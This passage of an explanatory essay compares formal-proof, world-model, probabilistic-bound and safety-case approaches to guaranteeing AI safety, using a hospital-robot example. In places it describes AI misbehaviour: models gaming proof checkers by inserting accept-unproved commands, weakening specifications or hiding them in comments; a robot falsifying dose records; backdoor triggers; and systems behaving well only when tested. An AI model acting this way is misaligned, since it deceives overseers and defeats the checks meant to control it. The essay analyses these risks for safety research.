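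The paper doesn't describe how the deliberation would work, and in practice developers may still make many of the decisions. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion would set the priorities in a car's rulebook. Developers would then resolve any remaining ambiguities until all the rules are ranked.

Publishing a specification also doesn't ensure that people understand its consequences. The smart home that failed to evacuate its residents in a fire followed rules that Dennis and Fisher thought many people would have approved. The public could reasonably debate whether one violation in a million nights is acceptable. They would be less likely to notice that someone had set the default utility for pain relief at 0.3, although that number could determine whether a delay counts as a violation.

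## World models: what the proof assumes about the world

To determine whether H2's medication will be late, a verifier needs both a specification and a world model that covers the pumps, the corridors and the staff. The 2006 method also had a world model, under other names.

### The world model of 2006

Bringsjord and colleagues' world model consisted of an ontology and the facts about the place where the robot works. The ontology covered the structure of time, events, actions and agents, the ordinary functions of arithmetic, and vocabulary for hospital matters.

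They expected the whole theory, including the code, to contain no more than four million formulas. The estimate concerned the speed of provers and doesn't show how accurately the formulas would describe a hospital.

People would write the formulas by hand, and the prover would treat them all as true. Suppose the floor plan shows an open corridor between the pharmacy and intensive care, but a porter locks a fire door there at night. R2 could prove that it will deliver the medication on time and then deliver it late. A designer who was only 90% sure that the door would be open would still have to either include the formula or leave it out.

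People learn the layout of a hospital by looking at it, and they infer from past nights that a corridor will be open tonight. A proof that assumes these things is no more reliable than the induction behind them. This weakens the 2006 argument against testing, which was that induction from past trials is unreliable.

### What a hand-written model leaves out

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) tests this kind of model with a thought experiment. A robot is in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans. Its only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who isn't there. A perfect ethical reasoner for a single rule is easy to build, so any wrongdoing must come from the robot's beliefs about the room.

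The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans. It had no rule that driving into a tower destroys the tower. The programmer can add one, but that rule alone won't cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another tower, or where a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things or move the towers, the programmer needs many more rules.

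Writing down every relevant rule would create a different problem, because the robot would have to work through a huge number of possible consequences before it moved. Briggs takes both difficulties from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the frame problem, which is how to identify an action's relevant consequences without checking all the irrelevant ones.

The operator can also lie. If the robot believes everything it hears, the operator can tell it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is green. If it trusts its own sensors instead, the operator can claim that the owner has given the tower away. Briggs imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who gives an unethical order. These lies no longer work, but the robot also becomes useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which, because it won't believe the explanation. To do better, the robot would have to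 work out whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the command will do, and still wants it done.

The ethical reasoner makes no mistake in any of these cases. Similarly, R1 might have a valid proof that it is permitted to switch off socket four, but from a theory that has no formula stating that H1's ventilator is plugged into that socket.

### The scale from 0 to 5

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The levels below are theirs, with examples added.

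| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A robot that learns by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show next |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A system that proposes explanations for late doses, tested against published studies of hospital delays |
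| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of the ward that pharmacists and engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of a pump derived from the physics of its motor and fluid |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a sorting algorithm always returns a sorted list |

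A probabilistic causal model describes what influences what and how likely each result is, so it can predict the effects of an intervention. The ward's records might show that doses are often late when an alarm is sounding, but they don't show whether silencing the alarm would make the doses earlier, which a causal model has to predict.

Level 5 ranks highest because its guarantee doesn't depend on any facts about the world, but few useful specifications can meet that standard. For example, whether a patient gets a dose on time depends on the world. The 2006 theory doesn't fit the scale neatly because experts could audit every formula in it, as at level 3, but it contains no probabilities.

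Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, when they know or can control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand may not be possible for a system that deals directly with human users, an economy or an ecosystem. In those cases, they want AI to produce the model.

One method is to have a language model write probabilistic programs, programs that make random choices. A program for the ward might randomly choose the nurse's response time and whether the pump jams, then calculate when the dose arrives. People could read the program and dispute its assumptions. The main difficulty would probably be making the program's predictions accurate.

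Another method is to learn the model from data. Many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues, like Bengio, suggest Bayesian induction over many theories. Because doing this exactly typically takes too much computation, they hope to approximate it with neural networks and sampling methods that become more accurate with more computation. They would also favour theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people could inspect them.

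The most ambitious method is to derive the model from physics. This would take an immense amount of computation, although designers could build the model from modules, as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

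### People as a set of possibilities

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose defining a set of ways a person might behave, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every member of the set, just as it must for every distribution in a credal set.

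Suppose a nurse may take between one and 20 minutes to answer a call, and a dose counts as late 15 minutes after it is due. If R2 calls the nurse when the dose is due, the specification fails for the slowest nurse, so R2 would have to call at least five minutes early. The verifier can calculate this without data on how often nurses are slow.

The same approach would cover Briggs's operator if the set included people who lie. But then the guarantee could not depend on anything the operator told the robot, and designers might end up with a robot that won't listen to people who make honest mistakes.

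The set also can't include everything a person could do. If it included a nurse who unplugs the ventilator and locks the door, no robot policy could satisfy the specification. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to leave out. That decision is an assumption about the world, like the assumption in 2006 that the corridor was open, though at least other people can see it and object.

### What happens if the model is wrong

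In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how errors in the model affect the guarantee. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps according to the world model. Suppose also that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

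The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − e. Multiplying these probabilities over n steps gives the formula.

| Chance of error per step, e | Number of steps, n | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | about 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 0.37 |

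When e is small, the result depends almost entirely on e times n. A model a thousand times more reliable therefore supports a guarantee for about a thousand times as many steps.

The calculation requires e to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none before*. Otherwise the formula can fail. Suppose the model is certain to go wrong exactly once in 1,000 steps, with every step equally likely. The chance of an error at any one step is 0.001, but the chance of completing all 1,000 steps without one is zero, not the 0.37 the formula gives. A safer formula for such cases is 1 − ne, which gives zero here and is almost the same as (1 − e)ⁿ when ne is small.

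With 720 decisions a night on the ward, an e of one in a million would limit the nightly chance of a violation only to about 720 in a million. To meet the overseers' limit, e would have to be as low as the required risk per decision, or roughly one error in 1,370 years of continuous operation. Even that leaves no allowance for the violations the model itself predicts.

The formula is pessimistic because many errors in a model do no harm. For example, H2 may still get the medication on time if the floor plan has a cupboard in the wrong place. But the formula is optimistic if designers estimate e from ordinary operation, because a policy that searches for highly rated plans may favour those whose risks the model underestimates. The error rate for those plans could then be much higher than the designers' estimate.

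### The model is not the world

The most serious objection to both programmes is that nobody can prove e is small. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) to argue that a proof of correctness concerns the relation between a program and a model, but the program acts on the world, and there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Proving that the station's software met its specification would not have helped if the specification left out the moon.

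James Fetzer described a similar gap between a program and the machine that runs it. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), he argued that people can prove things about an algorithm as an abstract structure, but that a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show that a particular machine will behave as the abstraction predicts.

Andrew Dickson applied the objection to guaranteed-safe AI in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). He argued that the most worrying threats from AI, such as engineered viruses, involve systems too complex to model accurately enough for a strong guarantee. He also doubted that AI would solve this problem in time.

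If these critics are right, the proof covers the part of the argument that was already least likely to be wrong. An expensive verification might reduce the chance of a logical error from one in a thousand to one in a billion while leaving a one-in-ten chance that the world model omits something important. The proof could even do harm if it led people to stop testing.

#### How the two programmes reply

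In "A Vindication of Program Verification" (2015), Bringsjord replied that Fetzer's position refutes itself. Anyone who accepts Fetzer's argument against verification has to rely on a physical brain or machine to check its steps. If physical unreliability made verification impossible, it would also undermine that argument. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can verify a program even in principle. It doesn't help with the moon at Thule, where the problem was a missing fact that more careful checking of the reasoning would not have supplied.

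Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for doubts the designers have thought of. If they are unsure how often pumps jam, for example, they can enter a range. But a model has to represent uncertainty over a list of possibilities, and the moon was not on the list. The designers could reserve some probability for unknown errors, as the calculation with e does, but they would have to estimate that probability without a proof.

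They also argue that the danger itself shows that good models are possible. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably, which it could hardly do in a world too chaotic to predict. This is a strong argument that accurate prediction is possible, but not that people could inspect the model making the predictions. Verifying is also harder than attacking, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier must account for every way an approved plan could do harm. The verifier can compensate by rejecting any plan whose effects it can't predict well, but this also blocks many harmless plans.

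Finally, they say that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety. Any approach relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes them explicit. In 2025, Ammann defended the programme on similar grounds, accepting that a guarantee is relative to its world model. This is true, but different approaches can rely on different beliefs. A trial on a real ward includes the locked fire door whether or not anyone thought of it. The trial may miss a fault that happens once in a thousand years, which a model of the pump could reveal. That is a good reason to use trials to look for errors in the model, and a reason not to replace trials with proof.

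#### Which assumptions survive

The 2006 method assumed that people could write down the relevant facts by hand. That is still reasonable for a lock, a chip or a pump under controlled conditions, but much less so for a hospital full of people. The method also assumed that these facts were simply true, an assumption that Dalrymple and colleagues replace with probabilities and sets of possibilities.

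Both programmes also need the model to include every important way that things can go wrong. The third condition in the 2024 proposal's definition explicitly requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. Critics like Smith are right that no verifier can confirm that this condition holds. But the guarantee is still useful, because a proof that would fail only if the model is wrong lets people concentrate on checking the model.

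### Bounding harm without knowing the right theory

Bengio and colleagues try to make the guarantee less dependent on any single model. Their cautious rule, described earlier, uses the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. The proof behind it assumes the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. A robot's observations usually aren't, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't need this assumption.

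The proof relies on a probabilistic limit on how far Bayesian updating can lower the probability of the true theory. If the theory's prior probability is p, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that its posterior never falls below δp. Misleading data may still make the theory look less plausible for a while.

Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. The price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, a trader could profit on average by buying the share and selling it when that happened. So the chance is at most 5%, which means that the posterior of the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

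The system uses this fact to make a shortlist of theories:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible.
2. It adds up the posteriors of each theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It keeps the theory if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of that total.
4. It uses the highest probability of harm that any theory on the shortlist predicts.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is at least δp at all times. If α is less than δp, the true theory then stays on the shortlist, because the total in step 2 is never more than 1. The highest prediction on the shortlist is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

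This changes the result for the ward, where the product rule let the robots pass when the low estimate of risk was 95% likely and the high estimate 5% likely. Suppose the two estimates started out equally likely and the overseers choose δ = 0.05. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. If they set α at 0.02, the high estimate stays on the shortlist, because 5% is more than 2%. The bound for the night is then 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the robots fail.

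They would pass if the high estimate became less than 2% likely. If the only evidence came from watching the ward, this would take about 105 million decisions without a violation, or roughly 400 years of nights. A thousand wards could provide the same evidence in about five months, but they would run without a guarantee in the meantime, so testing the pumps separately would be safer.

The theorem also suggests a way to deal with a robot that stops the pump's clock so that no dose is recorded as late. One theory might predict when harm *occurs* and another when harm is *recorded*. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two, so the system can't learn which one its overseers mean. But if α is small enough, both are very likely to stay on the shortlist until the first false record. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the system can reject the tampering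 before it happens. This protection may not last after a successful tampering, because the false record would be evidence for the wrong theory.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the "bandit" explode. The most rewarding actions therefore tend to be the most dangerous.

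They ran 10,000 episodes to compare several guardrails, each of which blocked an action if its estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high. One used the shortlist, one used the product rule, and one averaged the theories' predictions, weighted by plausibility. Another used the true theory, which the others weren't given.

With a small α, the shortlist guardrail caused few explosions but blocked almost everything, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as cautious as the shortlist with a small α, even though its assumptions did not hold in this setting.

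Even the cheating guardrail often failed when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The limit on each action's risk therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent will take.

The results confirm that the bound can be safe, but they don't show that it is useful. The conditions were also favourable, since the true theory was always among the candidates and there were few enough candidates for the computer to check them all. Neither condition would hold in a hospital. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to find a cautious theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

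### LawZero's honest predictor

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build an AI system called Scientist AI that could make such predictions. In the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. A guardrail blocks any action or answer that would raise the risk of harm too much compared with doing nothing.

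The training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, "The nurse wrote that the pump was working" can be a fact even if the pump was broken. The network treats "The pump was working" as a hypothesis that might explain the note. Bengio and colleagues hope the network will therefore learn to explain people's statements, lies and goals instead of imitating them.

The proposal requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. This is meant to make the predictor less likely to acquire goals of its own. Developers may not choose between versions of the network based on what happens after release. They may add those later events to the data for a new training run, but only as more facts to explain.

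In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictions. A scheming predictor might choose its predictions to push the number towards 5. A consequence-invariant predictor can't push it towards 5 from both above and below, because it must treat 5 and −5 as mirror images. But it could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

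Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a specified harm with too high a probability even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

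These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which would rarely happen by chance. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the harm. But dangerous predictors might share some feature that training does reward, such as coherence, and C would then be larger. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, a limit on this effect.

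LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Its claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety is too strong if safety means safety in the real world. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior, not by the true probabilities. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will underestimate it. The theorem doesn't cover such errors or deliberate misuse by people. It reduces the risk that the world model will deceive its users, but the gap between model and world that Smith described remains.

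The work is also at an early stage. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a finished algorithm for doing it. The team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. One experiment on LawZero's research page found that language models could often detect changes to their own internal activations, but this doesn't show whether a learned world model is accurate enough to limit harm.

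LawZero has funding for larger tests. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and dedicated computing facilities. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

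## Verifiers: from tests to proofs

LawZero plans to test its predictor experimentally, and a hospital that bought a guardrail based on it would presumably run its own trials. Researchers in both programmes argue that trials are not enough when a failure could kill someone.

### The case against relying on tests

Bringsjord and colleagues think only trials or proof could establish that software deserves trust. They prefer proof because a program can succeed in every trial and still fail later.

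Everything people know from experience is uncertain in this way, including that morphine relieves pain. Trials can't provide certainty, but they can show that a high failure rate is very unlikely. The practical problem is that supporting a rate below one in a million would take three million nights without a violation, which is more than 8,000 years for a single ward.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that trials can support a quantitative claim. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. Their main worry is that the inference holds only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around self-driving cars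 as they get used to sharing the road with them.

The assumption that tests represent real use is even weaker for powerful AI. Some users will be attackers looking for inputs that the testers missed. In the extreme case, someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. If the trigger is a particular 20-digit number, a million random tests have about one chance in 100 trillion of including it. Powerful AI will also change the conditions in which people use it, so old test inputs will become less representative over time. And a system may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

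In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A proof about every possible input would deal with all of these problems. It would cover inputs chosen by an attacker as well as those chosen by a tester, and it would apply to the system's behaviour outside tests even if the system could recognise when it was being tested. This is a better reason to want proof than the general unreliability of induction. But such a proof requires a verifier that can analyse the system, which is hard when the system is a neural network.

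Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers learned how strong steel is by breaking samples of it, so the example supports combining theory and tests more than replacing one with the other.

### What a proof adds to observation

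Any proof about a ward rests on observations, such as how often pumps jam, so proof moves the induction elsewhere instead of removing it. A critic can object to this, but moving the induction can avoid an enormous amount of testing, as well as making the premises explicit.

Fault trees, a common technique in safety engineering that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, work this way. Suppose H2's medication can come from either of two pumps and is late only if both fail on the same night. Testers run each pump for 3,000 nights without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same night is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Supporting the same figure by observing finished wards would take a thousand times as long.

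The saving depends on the added assumption that the pumps fail independently. If they share a socket that loses power once in 10,000 nights on average, the true risk is at least a hundred times the calculated bound. Trials of the whole ward might also miss such a rare failure. But the calculation states the independence assumption explicitly, so an electrician who reads it can check what the two pumps have in common.

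So we can use both trials and proof, although the 2006 argument presents them as a choice. It is more useful to decide which claims to test and which to prove.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries answer that question in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for letting R2 give H2's medication overnight might rest on four smaller claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

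- The dosing program never starts a dose without authorisation. A model checker has confirmed it.
- Each pump jams less than once in 1,000 nights. Bench tests support this.
- Nurses answer R2's calls within 15 minutes. The ward's records show how often they have done so.
- The night staff could take over if R2 stopped. They have practised it.

Only the claim about the dosing program is a theorem. A GS AI guarantee would require turning the other three claims into parts of a world model, with numbers or ranges attached. A safety case can use them as they are, so it is much easier to produce for a complicated system.

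A safety case is also much easier to get wrong than a proof. A proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, but no program can check whether a safety case has overlooked a hazard. Readers have to notice the omission themselves, and the developer who wrote the safety case has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

Dalrymple and colleagues see safety cases as compatible with their approach. They ask developers for a "positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees", which may rest on empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. They reject a case that has no numbers, or whose numbers come only from tests.

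*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why those models are safe enough to develop or deploy. Some company policies moved toward this. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind planned instead for internal councils to review its response once a model reached an alert threshold.

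OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover only this stage of training and not deployment, as The Indian Express points out.

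By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other processes, and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The new process is probably closer to September's structured documentation than to its north star, because seven weeks is a short time to reach the standards of aviation.

None of these commitments requires a proof, which is understandable because nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model. But if a model can detect tests, it could distort the evidence that its behaviour is aligned.

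### Eleven levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they provide. The levels below are theirs, but the examples are not.

| Level | What the verifier does | Example for R2's dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | The manufacturer vouches for it |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | Nurses try it out for an afternoon |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems | Every hospital robot has to deliver the same 200 doses |
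| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | Random patients, drugs and times |
| 4 | Chooses new inputs in light of how the system responded to earlier ones | A tool finds a dose that was almost late and tries variations on it |
| 5 | Does the same while also looking at the system's internal states | The tool searches for inputs that trigger rarely used parts of the program |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever | A random search that can reach every combination of inputs |
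| 7 | Combines this eventual coverage with a search guided by internal states | The random search starts where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Also states how much it has left uncovered after a finite run | "After tonight's run, 1% of combinations remain" |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A model checker goes through every state that a large program can reach |
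| 10 | Does the same with a proof that people can read, understand and check | The repaired drip, which has only three reachable states |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. If a verifier at level 7 or below runs for a month without finding a failure, nobody can tell how much it has left to check. A level 8 verifier provides that information. Suppose the dosing program has a million possible combinations of inputs, all equally likely, and the verifier has checked 990,000 of them without finding a violation. The remaining 10,000 might all be violations, so the probability of failure is at most 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the verifier would have to check all but one combination.

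Level 9 usually requires reasoning and not just a longer search, because a real program may have more combinations of inputs than any computer could check. A proof can cover a whole class of combinations at once, such as every dose due after midnight. It also doesn't depend on all combinations being equally likely. This matters when an attacker can choose the input, because they can pick one of the 10,000 combinations that the level 8 verifier didn't check.

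The scale is stricter than the same paper's definition of GS AI, which also accepts asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee without a rate of convergence belongs at level 6 or 7. Bengio's basic theorem also lacks a rate unless he adds further assumptions. I would use the scale, because a hospital has to decide on a particular night whether to switch the robots on.

A high verifier level also doesn't make up for a bad world model. If the model leaves out the socket that both pumps share, a level 9 bound may be less useful than a few level 2 tests with both pumps plugged in.

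### Who has to understand the proof

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted overseers to be able to follow the robot's reasoning, so they chose natural deduction and promised explanations in English. In the proof language they taught to students at Rensselaer, a proof looks like a short computer program. Its author might suppose the opposite of the desired conclusion and derive a contradiction. Running the file then prints the theorem if every step is valid. They asked readers to imagine a robot's control system finding and running such proofs.

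Dalrymple and colleagues demand far less of people. They consider level 9 sufficient if the verifier produces a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker, not the proof or the AI system. Parties that don't trust each other, such as two governments, could also each run their own checker on the same certificate, whereas an AI system's plain-English explanation of its proof might be mistaken or misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries have ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

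A human reader can still catch things that a checker can't, such as the claim in the Tom and Mary proof that love is always returned. Likewise, an overseer who read the one-step proof that R1 may end H1's life support would see at once that the fault lay in the code J.

One compromise is for people to read the theorem and the axioms and leave everything in between to the checker. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine of this kind for proofs that AI agents write in Lean, a formal language for mathematics and programs. The routine first confirms that the agent has not changed any character of the theorem or of the machine-generated code around it. Lean then lists every axiom the proof depends on, and the routine rejects the proof if the list includes any beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

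A hospital could adapt this approach. Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for four million formulas, but a proof that R2 may give a certain dose might use only forty of them as premises. The overseers could read those forty and skip the inference steps between them. If one premise were that the corridor is open at night, an overseer might remember that the fire door is closed then and see that the premise is false.

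The argument for trusting only a small checker does not apply to every tool called a verifier. *P³* (2026) distinguishes Lean, which requires an explicit proof or a script that generates one, from the program verifiers Dafny and Verus. Users of the latter two annotate a program with hints, and a solver does the rest. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that when Verus passes a program, nobody can re-check the solver's verdict outside Verus. Such solvers are large and complicated, so trusting one is a much bigger commitment than trusting a checker of a few hundred lines.

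### Who finds the proof

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues planned for automatic theorem provers to do most of the proving, with people helping when the provers got stuck. They would translate each deontic logic into first-order logic, because the fastest provers used it. They admitted that finding proofs would still take time, but were encouraged by annual competitions in which provers kept getting faster. They also found that each new logic was easier to implement than the last, since similar logics could share code. They predicted that programmers would one day use standard libraries of ethical reasoning.

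Larger proofs about real software needed far more human help. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Few organisations could afford this much labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) say formal verification remains a niche activity because of the human labour it requires.

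Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the labour. Their plan, which draws on Szegedy's, starts with a language model that translates the literature of mathematics and computer science into formal statements. A second model tries to prove these statements. Each success provides training data for both models. The prover trains on the proof, and the translator trains on the formal statement, which is probably a correct translation if it can be proved and is useful in the same way as the original. Once such tools existed, verifying each new AI system would take much less work than verifying the first, whereas thorough testing takes about as much work every time.

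They also wanted the prover to be harmless. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it. In 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues instead used general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to write proofs. The case for relying on those proofs therefore rests entirely on the checker, since the prover's knowledge is no longer restricted.

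Models have tried to get round checkers. Bursuc and colleagues found that some inserted a command that tells the checker to accept an unproved statement, and others replaced the requirement with one that is always true. The researchers could block both tricks automatically. They also anticipated a cleverer trick, in which a model opens a comment in one part of the file and closes it in another so that the checker skips the specification in between, but no model tried it.

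### What AI systems can prove

Machine-checked mathematics improved first. Bursuc and colleagues report that in August 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover proved 78.1% of formalised past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and more than half of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. It also solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, using a separate engine for geometry.

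One of the proof tasks for Serbanuta and colleagues' agents concerned a program that reverses the digits of a number. The program keeps two values, the digits still to process and the result so far, and repeatedly moves the last digit of the first to the end of the second. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321).

To prove that this works for every number, the agent has to find an invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop starts again. Here, the invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give the right answer. This is true at the start, each pass through the loop keeps it true, and when no digits remain, it implies the result is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean using it in about two minutes.

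#### Benchmarks and success rates

Bursuc and colleagues built a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The team, from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT, includes Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper. They collected 12,504 specifications from verification benchmarks, ordinary programming problems and the documentation of mathematical software, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. In most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the error messages from each attempt before the next.

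The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models succeeded, they solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved noticeably fewer. So in 2025, AI was more successful in Dafny and Verus, where people had to trust a solver, than in Lean, where a small checker makes the final check on each proof. When the experimenters read a sample of the successes, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations.

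Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, made a harder test from 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs from English descriptions for 97.5% of the problems. When the model was given both the program and its specification, Verus accepted its proofs for only 13.8%. The model completed the whole sequence of specification, program and proof for 6.8%.

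Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that they derived from these problems. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The researchers work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the tool, but anyone with the files can check the proofs in Lean. The team then repeated the exercise with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, and used Opus only for the 179 theorems that Luna failed to prove, which cut the recorded cost to $643.

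| Study | Task | Language | Stricter count | More generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof | Dafny | 67.5% (best model) | 82% (any of nine models) |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof | Verus | 30.9% (best model) | 44% (any of nine models) |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof | Lean | 17.9% (best model) | 27% (any of nine models) |
| Xie and colleagues | Proof only | Verus | 13.8% (GPT-5.5, one attempt) | |
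| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only, 50 problems with the longest known proofs | Verus | 36% (Opus 5.5, first attempt) | 98% (up to ten attempts) |
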